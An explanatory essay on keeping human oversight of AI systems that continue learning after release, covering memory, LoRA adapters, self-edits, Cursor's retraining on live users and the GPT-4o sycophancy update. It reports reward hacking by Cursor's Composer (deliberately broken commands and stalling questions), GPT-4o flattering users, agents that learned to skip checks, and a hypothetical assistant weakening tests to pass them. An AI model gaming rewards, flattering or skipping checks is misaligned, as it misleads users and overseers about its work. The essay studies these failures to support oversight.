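# Keeping human oversight of AI systems that go on learning after release

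## What changes when a deployed AI system keeps learning

Continual learning is lasting change in an AI system's behaviour caused by what it experiences while in use. For example, a customer-service program might handle refunds differently in June because of complaints it received in May. Most of the AI products that people know learn only before release. This difference matters to whoever is responsible for a system that keeps learning, because human oversight has developed around systems that don't. Human oversight here means people's ability to know what a system does, direct it, and stop or correct it in time.

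### Train, freeze, test, release

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks. Each contains billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts the weights until the network behaves usefully. The developer then freezes the weights, tests the model and releases it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety evaluations depend on this freeze, which is easy to overlook. Conversations with users don't change the weights. To improve the model, the developer gathers feedback, trains a new version, tests it and releases it, so each version does all its learning before release.

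Suppose a government institute spends three weeks trying to get a model to write malware and reports that the model refuses. The model people use two months later has the same weights, so the report still describes it and will do so until the developer ships a new version. The report has limits, since testers overlook things and a language model's output is partly random, so even a careful test only estimates a tendency. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that testing frozen systems has well-documented faults. Even so, those tests at least examine the same model that people use. Outsiders also have to take it partly on trust that the model hasn't changed, because, as the Oxford authors note, companies disclose little about how often they change a model.

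All oversight depends on that fixed object. People know what the system does because someone tested the same version that is now in use. They direct it through training and through instructions from the developer, the operator (the organisation that deploys the system and sets its standing instructions) and the user, and nothing else has a lasting influence on it. They can correct it because every copy has the same faults, and the developer can withdraw the faulty version. Once the system learns in use, it no longer matches the system that was tested, what it learns also shapes its behaviour, and a fault may exist in only one customer's copy.

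### Four levels of learning

"Learning in use" covers mechanisms whose effects last for quite different lengths of time. Pacchiardi and colleagues sort systems by where the change takes place. In the table below, the context window is the text a language model can process at one time, and a session is one stretch of interaction within a single window.

| Level | What changes | How long the change lasts | Example |
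|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | No change to last | A model that answers each query independently |
| Learning within a session | The contents of the context window | Until the session ends | A chatbot that heeds a correction from earlier in the conversation |
| Learning through stored memory | Files or records outside the weights | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; files of "skills" that the system writes and rereads |
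| Learning through changed weights | The weights, or the way the system's parts connect | Across sessions | A model that trains on its users' corrections as it serves them |

A system can combine several of these, and it can learn separately for each user or pool everyone's experience in one shared model. A system that learns only within a session carries nothing into the next one, so it can still be treated as frozen for most oversight purposes, though Pacchiardi and colleagues use that word only for the stricter case in the table's first row. The distinction becomes less clear as sessions grow longer. These researchers also report that current models' abilities and safeguards already degrade over long conversations.

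A little notation shows what the levels have in common. Let *z* stand for the internal state of the system: its weights, its stored memory, the conversation so far, and anything else inside it that bears on what it does next. The system receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*, and its surroundings return some feedback *r*, such as a user's complaint or an error message. From *x*, *y* and *r* the system's update mechanism turns the old *z* into a new one. The system draws each output from the distribution

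p(· | z, x),

which gives the probability of every possible output, given the state *z* and the input *x*. In a frozen system *z* never moves from its value at release, call it *z*₀, and so the distribution depends on *x* alone. The same question gets the same spread of answers in March and in October, from every user.

In a learning system, the testers sample from p(· | z₀, x), while users some weeks later receive outputs from p(· | z, x). The test results apply to the later system only to the extent that these two distributions agree on the inputs that matter. Often they will agree closely. For example, storing a customer's name changes *z* but has almost no effect on behaviour. But the size of a change to *z* does not reliably predict the size of the change in behaviour. Copies of the same release also soon develop different values of *z*, because they meet different users and tasks. Each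 copy's outputs partly determine its later inputs, which makes the copies diverge further.

The Oxford paper uses "continual learning" more narrowly, only for changes to weights. It sets memory features aside because someone can delete a stored document that does harm, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That difference directly affects people's ability to correct a system, but it has much less effect on their ability to know what the system will do. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents (systems that act through tools as well as answer), gives an example. Anthropic's model Opus 5 was working through a series of machine-learning tasks. On one of them it began with a large comparison of five models, waited for the comparison to finish, and reached the deadline with nothing to submit. It diagnosed the mistake correctly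 and wrote itself a standing rule to produce a valid submission within about three minutes, before any tuning. On the next two tasks the rule prevented another empty submission, but it also cut exploration short, and the quality of the final work fell both times. One sentence in a file had changed how the agent approached its work without any change to its weights, so an evaluator who had tested the agent before the failure would have tested it without that rule.

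So the wider definition suits the purpose better. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark of 120 multi-stage workplace tasks, also defines learning broadly, as an update to the model's parameters, the lasting state of the software around it, or both.

### Forgetting, and what else a network can forget

When a system learns by changing its weights, its older abilities suffer, a problem that keeping a notes file does not cause. The same weights take part in many abilities, and training on new material changes them to suit that material. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) defines this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, as a drop in performance on old tasks after the system learns new ones. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the first observations back more than 35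 years, to very small networks, and notes some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones.

A model that keeps learning can forget its safety training. After the bulk of a model's training, its developer trains it further to refuse dangerous requests and behave decently, and this conduct is stored in the same weights as everything else. The Oxford researchers write that no firewall separates "safety weights" from "capability weights". An update meant to teach a coding assistant one firm's conventions could unintentionally weaken its refusal to write malware, and its coding work might show no sign of the loss.

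This argument is based on how networks store what they learn. No one has yet documented such a loss in a general-purpose product that trains itself in use, at least partly because such products hardly exist. Pacchiardi and colleagues seem to describe the evidence fairly when they call the erosion of safeguards through changed weights plausible, based on similar cases from deliberate, one-off retraining.

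Some methods reduce forgetting. Developers mix old data with the new, or leave the main weights unchanged and train a small added set. Janetzky and colleagues reconstruct old training data from the network and train on it together with the new data. Google Research has published a "sleep" method, described in Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* (2026), in which the model uses scheduled offline phases to move what it learned during use into new parameters instead of overwriting old ones. When tested on a sequence of unfamiliar languages, the model forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. But the results for these methods concern image recognition, factory data, translation, recall, factual knowledge and mathematics. A method that preserves a model's languages may or may not preserve its refusals, so an overseer would want refusals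 measured directly.

### Why developers want it anyway

A model that stops learning at release becomes outdated. A coding assistant whose training ended in January has no information about software libraries released in March, and it can repeat the same error in a firm's code even after a hundred corrections. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a widely followed podcast on AI, wrote in June 2025 that the lack of continual learning was a "huge huge problem" that researchers would not solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with him on the podcast some months later. According to Transformer, people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems", and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that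 "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Patel makes the commercial argument for continued learning in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Developers train models on tasks that a computer can replay thousands of times and score automatically. They can't do this with winning a court case or building a company, which happens once, slowly, in the real world. The information a model would need for such work appears only when people use the model, and at present it is wasted. Patel estimates that laboratories use 30 to 50 per cent of their computing power to serve users, which does little to improve the model.

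Patel also presents the opposing view, that a model's weights never need to change in use. If an employee takes six months to become productive, perhaps a model could hold those six months in its context window and learn the job by reading. Context windows have grown enormously, and further training has made models better at learning within them. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects continued scaling to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any special method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models at roughly their present level would transform the economy even if continual learning never came. Patel replies that a record that grows with every user cannot scale, and that compressing experience into weights is part of what makes people good at generalising from it. He also takes Amodei's remark that models may do worse on contexts longer than those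 they trained on as a hint that skill at short tasks does not automatically extend to long ones.

Nobody has settled whether a model can use months of experience stored as text as well as it could use the same experience absorbed into its weights. The answer matters as much for oversight as for capability. If text is enough, the tested weights can stay in place and people can read most of what the system has learned. If it isn't, commercial pressure will push developers towards updating the weights, which people can neither read nor easily undo.

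There is already evidence that continual learning helps in narrow industrial uses. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) examined five years of maintenance data from the engineering company Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. Bosch uses models to judge from sensor readings when machines need attention. Each new configuration required an update, but older ones stayed in production and still needed good predictions. The machines generated too much data for the company to keep all of it and retrain from scratch. Continual-learning methods cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning (further training on the new data alone) and a separate model for each configuration. However, the data come from one company, and maintenance records eventually show whether a prediction was right, while a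 general assistant seldom gets such clear feedback.

### Where things stand in December 2026

Learning through stored memory is already common. Chatbots keep notes about their users between sessions, and coding agents maintain files of skills and lessons. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) tested a method by which an agent builds up and checks such knowledge. The method raised the share of tasks passed by 4.2 to 21.7 percentage points across three models without changing their weights. On one of the models, Opus 4.6, the estimated cost per task rose from $0.19 to $0.80.

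Some narrow systems retrain on a short cycle. *Look Before You Launch* (2026) describes LEAP, a program that chooses hardware for AI training jobs. Every night it retrains on the last 30 days of results, about 750,000 job attempts, and the jobs it placed that day become training data for the next night's model. Each run saves a fixed, numbered version and switches production over to it, so LEAP is a series of frozen models, each used for about a day. Unless human reviewers can finish their review within a day, this differs little from continuous learning for them. *CARE* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that learns at two levels. Its operators retrain the model on repaired versions of its own failures and also revise the skill files and procedures it follows. In June, the German firm MVTec added a continual-learning feature to its image-inspection software for factories (Automation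 World, *Deep Learning Software Upgrade*, 2026).

Continued learning after release is also becoming a commercial product. According to Inc. Russia, the start-up Trajectory sells a platform that collects feedback from a customer's working applications and automatically retrains an openly available model on it. Its clients include Harvey and Rogo, whose systems use the platform to learn the finer points of contract analysis and company valuation. The founders insist that people keep control of the learning process, but this is their own description of their product.

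The most capable general-purpose models, usually called frontier models, still have fixed weights after release. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba released between 9 and 18 November, all as named versions in the usual way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a stated knowledge cutoff of June 2026. A check of the news on 4 December 2026 found no frontier model whose weights change in use, though Douglas's forecast has a few weeks left to run.

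Research is closer to models that keep learning after release than products are. Google has published its sleep method, which it publicised on 27 October, but no model on sale includes it. On 16 November researchers from six American universities posted a preprint in which an openly available model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights with the ordinary training tools switched off. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) gives the details. In the best of eight reported sessions, the model's accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. In five of the eight it withdrew its edit, and three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. No one has replicated the result. The researchers ask that a person approve every model made this way.

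## Listing what the system can change about itself

Whoever oversees a learning system needs a list of the parts that can change, because tests, monitors and approvals only cover parts that somebody knows about. Lasting updates can go into five places: the weights, the context window, stored memory, the software around the model, and the tools it can use. For each place, the list should state how an update happens, what record it leaves and what is needed to remove it.

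Suppose a company runs a coding assistant for its 200 engineers. The assistant keeps notes on each engineer, maintains a shared folder of skill files (written procedures for recurring jobs, such as releasing a new version), and retrains a small set of weights every night on the day's work. Each of these mechanisms already exists in some real system.

The assistant's permissions are a better starting point for this list than its advertised features. Its documentation may mention only memory and nightly training, but if its account can also write to the repository that holds its startup program, that program belongs on the list too, even if nobody intended the assistant to edit it.

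### Context and stored memory

The context window changes with every message and every file the assistant opens. The transcript records these changes if the operator keeps it, and closing the session removes their effect. Wilf-Townsend (2025) mentions in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that Anthropic's Claude writes summaries for itself in long sessions to preserve some of the content. An error in a summary can affect everything that follows, and an overseer can find it only by comparing the summary with the original exchange.

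Stored memory outlasts the session. Suppose an engineer says on Monday that the payment tests take forty minutes and that the assistant should skip them while she is drafting.

1. The model outputs a command to save a note, for instance "Skip payment tests, they are slow."
2. The surrounding software writes the note to a file, ideally with the date, the engineer's name and a link to the session.
3. On Thursday she opens a new session, and the software searches her notes for any that bear on her request. A common method converts the request and each note into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the closest matches. If there are few notes, the software may load them all.
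4. The software places the chosen notes in the context window, where the model processes them together with the request.

The note has no effect until a search retrieves it, so it can go unused for months and then change how the assistant handles one kind of request. This note also leaves out the engineer's condition that the shortcut was only for drafting. Removing it means deleting the text, its entry in the search index, and any summary or later note that the model derived from it.

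Some systems store whole past attempts instead of short notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested a model with nine billion weights on 109 tasks in four settings, including repairing one code library and correcting queries to one database. The software put the agent's earlier attempts and their outcomes back into its context window. It scored each task before the agent could learn from it, so any gain had to come from other tasks. Average success rose from 28.8 to 49.4 per cent under the best storage rule. This rule kept only successful attempts and stopped adding more once the allotted space was full, so the earliest successes stayed in memory for the whole run. Another rule automatically deleted the oldest attempts to make room.

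The stored attempts also made the agent less careful. On the database tasks, it increasingly submitted answers without first querying the data, and it submitted more wrong answers as well as more correct ones. On the last task of one run, all 16 of its attempts skipped the query, while all 16 attempts by the unadapted model began with one. All 32 attempts failed. Someone reading the stored attempts would probably have found ordinary database work and no rule about skipping checks. An overseer can read what the system has stored, but may need tests to find out how that material affects its behaviour.

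### Surrounding software and tools

A language model acts through ordinary software, which assembles its context, runs its commands and decides when to call it again. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) describes a line of research on agents that modify their own code or instructions. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task. In principle, this definition includes rewriting the surrounding software, but the paper's experiments let the model choose only training data and training settings.

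If the software's files are under version control, edits are logged with who changed which line and when. Restoring the old file removes the edit but doesn't undo what the edited program did in the meantime. If the assistant ran for a week with a looser rule for saving notes, the extra notes remain. Pacchiardi and colleagues group changes to an agent's architecture with changes to its weights, but an inventory should list them separately because a person can read a changed program.

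The assistant gains a tool when it writes a script and saves it for reuse, or when somebody connects it to another service. Pacchiardi and colleagues treat tools and permissions separately from general abilities, because tools and permissions matter in specific situations that a general measure of ability doesn't capture. An assistant with the same weights as yesterday can interrupt a live service today if it has since received a login for the deployment system. The script and the permissions log are the record. To remove the tool, someone has to delete the script, revoke the login and cancel any job the assistant has scheduled with it.

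### Weights and small add-on weights

A full weight update produces a new file of billions of numbers. Comparing it with the old file shows which numbers changed, but nobody can tell from the comparison how the system's behaviour changed. The dependable way to remove the update is to restore a copy saved before it, which also discards everything the system learned later.

Many systems use a cheaper method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A neural network's weights sit in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves an original matrix *W* unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the network computes with

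*W* + *BA*

Low-rank adaptation keeps a weight matrix *W* fixed and adds to it the product of two smaller matrices, *B* and *A*, multiplied by a constant. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, which together form the adapter. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, so together they contain about 262,000 numbers, one sixty-fourth as many.

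The adapter is a separate file, and unloading it restores the original model, so a LoRA update is usually much easier to undo than a full update. But some developers permanently add *BA* to *W* to save computing time, which leaves no separate file to unload. When an adapter trains every night, each night's training changes the same numbers, so the operator can drop the whole adapter or go back to an earlier copy, but can't remove one night's training and keep the rest. A useful record therefore includes each night's training data and settings, along with the adapter itself.

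### Training notes that a model writes for itself

Usually people choose what a model trains on. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT, 2025) describes SEAL, a method in which the model writes its own training material. A model with seven billion weights read a short passage and listed facts that followed from it. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, then asked the model questions about the passage without showing it again. For each passage, they tried several lists, kept the one that led to the best answers, and trained the model to write more lists like it. They did this for two rounds of 50 passages each.

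The table gives the percentage of questions the model answered correctly without access to the passage, after training on one passage or on 200 together.

| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage alone | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own notes, before SEAL training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and notes by GPT-4.1, a larger model | 46.3 | 39.4 |
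| Passage and the model's own notes, after SEAL training | 47.0 | 43.8 |

So most of the improvement came from the notes themselves, and practice at writing them added to it. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. Its choices led to correct answers 72.5 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent before SEAL training. That test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had picked because a well-configured model could solve them.

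The method needs ready-made questions to score each passage, and most workplace documents don't come with them. Scoring one self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds. When the researchers applied edits one after another, performance on earlier passages gradually fell, even with LoRA. SEAL does give overseers an advantage over most weight training, because its self-edits are text. Keeping them provides a readable record of what the model was meant to learn, though not of the side effects.

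SEAL belongs to a wider family of methods called test-time training, which adjust a model's weights while it works on a task. Wilf-Townsend uses the term as another name for continual learning, but many of these adjustments are temporary. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on an agent's own recent text after every five steps of a task and discarded the adapter when the task ended. This sometimes reinforced failure, because an agent that was stuck produced repetitive text, trained on it and became more likely to repeat itself. The researchers corrected for this by reducing the influence of repeated phrases. On simulated household tasks, the strongest model succeeded 50.7 per cent of the time without test-time training, 53.1 per cent with the uncorrected method and 55.7 per cent with the corrected one. Another model did slightly worse with the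 uncorrected method than with no training.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also used LoRA but kept one adapter throughout each series of tasks. With reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that scored well, the adapter alone raised success to 37.0 per cent. When the adapter was combined with stored attempts, success reached 51.6 per cent and the agent resumed more of the checks it had been skipping. A different training method, used alone, lowered average success to 27.1 per cent. An inventory entry should state how long an adapter lasts, because "LoRA adapter" could mean one that lasts for a single task or one that lasts for months.

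More recent methods let the system make more decisions about its own training. In *Agentic-TTT* (2026), the system decides whether to train or answer with its existing weights, which training method to use, and whether an existing adaptation is enough. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes methods that move past errors or long stretches of context into the weights. Overseers can then no longer read this material as text unless the operator archives it first.

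### Cursor's retraining on live users

The clearest public account of frequent weight updates in a product comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains that the learning signal is whether the user accepts a suggestion. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing a suggestion earns on average

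0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25,

so training pushes the model to speak up only when it has at least a one-in-four chance of being right. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Jain describes no tests between training and release.

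Composer, Cursor's coding agent, has a longer cycle and more checks. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from user interactions, converts users' responses into reward scores and adjusts all the weights. It then runs sets of tests on the new version, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if there are no significant regressions. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the retrained model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The post names no test of refusals or other safety behaviour.

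Composer also learned to exploit its reward, which is called reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which spared it the negative score. Cursor then started counting these examples as failures. The model also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

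Jackson and colleagues argue that live users make it harder for a model to get away with such exploits, because people trying to get work done object when it cheats. This seems right for faults that users notice. But a single clarifying question looks like good behaviour, and in this case the pattern became clear only in a chart of editing rates. Cursor also reports unexpected reward hacking without live users, in the artificial training tasks for a later model, Composer 2.5.

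Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count new versions that a provider releases as continual learning, and each Composer update is technically a new version. The distinction matters little to an overseer, because a company whose engineers use Composer may have a different model in the afternoon from the one it had in the morning. The company's inventory should therefore list the supplier's updates as well as its own.

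### Three properties that decide how much oversight is lost

The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes learning systems by whether their updates are bounded, whether those updates are legible, and whether they affect one instance or many. All three are matters of degree.

Updates are bounded if the system can move only a limited distance from the tested version. Discarding an adapter after each task firmly limits how much change can build up. A cap on the size of a notes file is a weaker limit, since a single line can change how an agent works. The small size of a LoRA adapter is no guarantee either, because it limits how many parameters can change but does little to limit the resulting behaviour.

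An update is legible if a person can read and understand it. Updates in plain text are legible, but updates to weights currently mostly aren't. Some systems fall in between. They store the network's internal activity for a known document, so an overseer can at least look up the document.

An update can be private to one user's copy or shared across all copies. If learning is private, a bad lesson harms only one engineer's work, but a company with 200 assistants has to check each one. If learning is shared, the company has only one state to inspect, but a mistake reaches every user at once. Sharing also lets goals spread from one instance to another.

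The essay favours learning through text because an overseer can read what the system has stored, filter it, and delete memories when the system has moved too far from its tested state. Filtering stored text is also more precise than filtering inputs, because it covers what the system retained. The essay concedes that the hardest problems, such as those in mathematics or cancer research, may need weight updates without a fixed limit.

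The main weakness of storing what an agent learns as text is that text is easy to copy. Anyone who copies the files can start another agent with the same habits, and so can the agent itself, without stealing any weights. The essay still considers hidden spread through unreadable shared memory the greater danger. For the coding assistant, copying is mostly a practical nuisance. A skill file in a shared repository ends up on the laptop of every engineer who downloads it, and deleting the central file leaves those copies in place. Someone also has to read all this text. If the assistant writes ten notes a day for each of 200 engineers, reading all 2,000 at ten seconds each takes about five and a half hours a day.

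### The coding assistant's inventory

The company's list might look like the one below. It leaves out the assistant's main weights because they stay fixed until the supplier releases a new version.

| Part | How it changes | Record | Removal | Bounded? | Legible? | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Messages and opened files enter it | Session transcript | Close the session | Yes | Yes | No |
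| Stored memory: notes | The assistant writes notes about each engineer | Dated text file linked to the session | Delete the note, its index entry and anything derived from it | Only in file size | Yes | No, one set per engineer |
| Stored memory: skill files | The assistant edits them after completing a job | Version history | Restore the old version and replace local copies | No | Yes | All 200 engineers |
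| Surrounding software | The assistant can edit its startup program, which is in the same repository | Version history | Restore, restart and undo side effects | No | Yes | All 200 engineers |
| Tools | The assistant saves scripts; administrators connect services | Script files and permission log | Delete the script, revoke the login and cancel scheduled jobs | By its permissions | Mostly | All 200 engineers |
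| Weights: LoRA adapter | Nightly training on code changes that engineers accepted or rejected | Adapter file, training data and settings for each night | Unload it, or load an earlier night's copy | No, each night builds on the last | No | All 200 engineers |

One event can change several rows. On Monday, the assistant saves the remark about slow payment tests in the engineer's notes. If it also adds the shortcut to the skill file for releases, all 200 engineers get it. That night's training includes her Monday session, in which she accepted changes that had never gone through the payment tests, so the adapter may shift towards skipping slow tests in general. When she deletes the note on Friday, the lesson remains in the skill file and the adapter. In the combined system that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested, each round of attempts likewise supplies both the stored context and the training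 data for the adapter. To find everywhere a lesson ended up, the company needs to label every note, skill edit and training example with the session it came from.

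## Deciding who directs the system

When the coding assistant turns one engineer's remark about slow tests into a rule for everyone, it follows direction that nobody responsible for releases gave it. The company can trace where the lesson went to find out what to delete. It also has to decide how much the assistant may let experience direct its behavior, and which instructions it must follow no matter what it learns. The word "autonomy" doesn't help much with these decisions, because people use it for systems that choose their own route to a goal, systems that choose their own lessons, and systems whose goals change.

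### Three kinds of independence

Any capable agent chooses its own steps. If an engineer asks an AI assistant to fix a failing login test, the assistant decides which files to open and which change to try first. A model that doesn't learn after release can do this too, and an observer sees only different routes to the requested result.

Some systems also choose what to learn and from which signal. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, use a hotel robot as their example. Its job is to greet guests by name. When it sees a face, it measures how far the face is from its stored picture of each guest it knows, and takes the smallest result as the novelty score:

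novelty(*x*) = min over known guests *i* of distance(*x*, guest *i*)

If the score reaches a set threshold, the robot treats the person as new. It asks his name, takes some pictures and trains itself to recognise him, and no engineer starts or supervises the training. A relevance check stops it from learning about objects it doesn't need to greet, a risk module assesses the consequences of a mistake, and the robot's job stays the same throughout.

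Whoever sets the threshold and the relevance check still has some control over what the robot learns, but may lose it, since Liu and colleagues want every part of the system to learn, including these two. They also suggest that a self-driving car facing an unfamiliar black patch on the road could ask the passenger what to do, follow the answer and remember it. One passenger's advice would then guide the car when others ride in it. The program they built is more modest, matching typed commands to actions that an application's developer has already defined and learning new phrasings as people talk to it.

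An overseer can treat a system's goal as the result its behaviour keeps working towards in different situations. Suppose the coding assistant has instructions to deliver working software, but for months the engineers accept whatever passes the tests. It might come to aim for passing the tests, even if that means weakening them. The engineers' requests and most of the results would look the same as before.

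| Kind of independence | What people still decide | How it shows in use |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the steps | The goal and all lasting changes | Varied routes to the requested result |
| Choosing what to learn | The goal, and any limits on learning | New skills or habits that nobody requested |
| Changing the goals | Only what they enforce from outside | The same instruction leads to a different result, and repeating it doesn't help |

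The hotel robot chooses its lessons without changing its goal. But a system's practical aims can shift even when people choose every lesson, as happened to ChatGPT in April 2025.

### The order of authority

A deployed model receives instructions from several parties, and sometimes they conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company wants its models to resolve these conflicts. The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of intended behaviour, ranks the company's rules first, then the operator's instructions (OpenAI calls operators "developers"), then the user's, with guidelines on matters such as tone at the bottom. Neither users nor operators can lift the hard rule against helping someone make a bomb, but the model will generally insult a user who asks it to for fun, because the policy against abuse is only a default. In the spec's October 2025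 edition, OpenAI (2025) told models to obey users and operators except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safer answer.

*On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on an earlier edition, adds the rule that an explicit instruction overrides an implicit one of equal rank. By default, text from untrusted sources has no authority, so a command hidden in a web page shouldn't count.

This ranking does not cover learning signals. In the earlier notation, an instruction is part of the input *x*, while learning changes the internal state *z* and so changes how the system responds to the same instruction. Suppose the operator's standing instructions require the assistant to run every test, but its nightly training rewards skipping some. The training makes the model less likely to run the tests without giving it a conflicting instruction that it could rank against the operator's. Text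 that had no authority, such as a customer's email or a web page, can also gain influence through learning if it ends up in stored memory or in the training data.

OpenAI's rules for defaults can conflict sharply with training on user feedback. A model may infer a user's preferred tone from hints, but it may depart from truthfulness and objectivity only on an explicit instruction, because these defaults, OpenAI writes, "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". A thumbs-up is such a hint, and training on millions of them changes the default for everyone. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour contrary to its spec, and says it treats this as a serious bug.

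### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented example is an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with reward signals for correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec and whether users like the answer. This update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

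A simplified calculation shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this. Let training give weight λ to users' ratings and 1 − λ to the primary signal. Compared with a candid answer, a flattering one loses *a* points on the primary signal and gains *b* points in ratings. Training then favours flattery when

λ*b* > (1 − λ)*a*, which means λ > *a*/(*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, the tipping point is one third. Starting from zero, a change that raises λ by 0.2 leaves the candid answer ahead on its own, but two such changes bring λ to 0.4, and training starts to reward flattery. These numbers are invented. OpenAI's account contains no weights, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment.

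OpenAI's standard tests of the update before release mostly looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the test results were favourable, a decision it later called wrong.

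The user trial was weak evidence because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. The model had learned to earn approval, so it also earned approval in the trial. An operator who checks any learning system only with the signal it learns from will tend to get favorable results.

OpenAI watched the new version for two days after release. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So explicit instructions could still partly counteract the learned tendency, but OpenAI didn't rely on them. In its first public statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its community forum, the company said it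 had focused too much on short-term feedback.

GPT-4o was not learning from its users as it served them. People picked the signals, ran the training and approved the release, but the model still came to behave in a way the Model Spec explicitly discouraged. A system that retrained on ratings every night would have no launch decision at which a tester could object, unless its operator created one. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems such as deception or personality even when user trials look good, and to test for sycophancy before each release. This single case shows that training on a signal can override a written rule despite professional review, but not how often that happens, and no published experiment isolates the effect of the ratings.

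### Research that aims for less human direction

Some researchers see human approval of each answer as a limit on what AI can achieve. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that an agent that learns from experts' judgements can't discover strategies the experts underrate. They want "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. A language tutor might learn from exam results, a health assistant from heart rate and sleep, and a materials-design program from measured strength. Such agents would learn over months or years, and might reason in ways unlike human thought.

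Their leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a formal proving system. That result is impressive, but formal mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of learning because software can check whether a proof is valid. Data from a heart-rate monitor can't establish in the same way whether health advice was good.

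In Silver and Sutton's sketch, a user gives an agent a broad goal, such as getting fitter. A neural network combines the user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a single reward, and the agent learns to raise that reward rather than any one measurement. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network, so that it can drop or reweight measurements that misdirect the agent. The user's satisfaction is therefore the top-level goal, and a small amount of human feedback can guide extensive independent learning.

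After GPT-4o, user satisfaction looks like a doubtful top-level goal. Silver and Sutton's own distinction partly answers this concern. A user who says a month later that her back hurts less is reporting a consequence, while a user who gives a thumbs-up to a flattering answer is reporting how it felt to read. Their scheme needs the first kind of report, but the second is much easier to collect. The scheme also has no separate place for operator or developer rules that the user might dislike.

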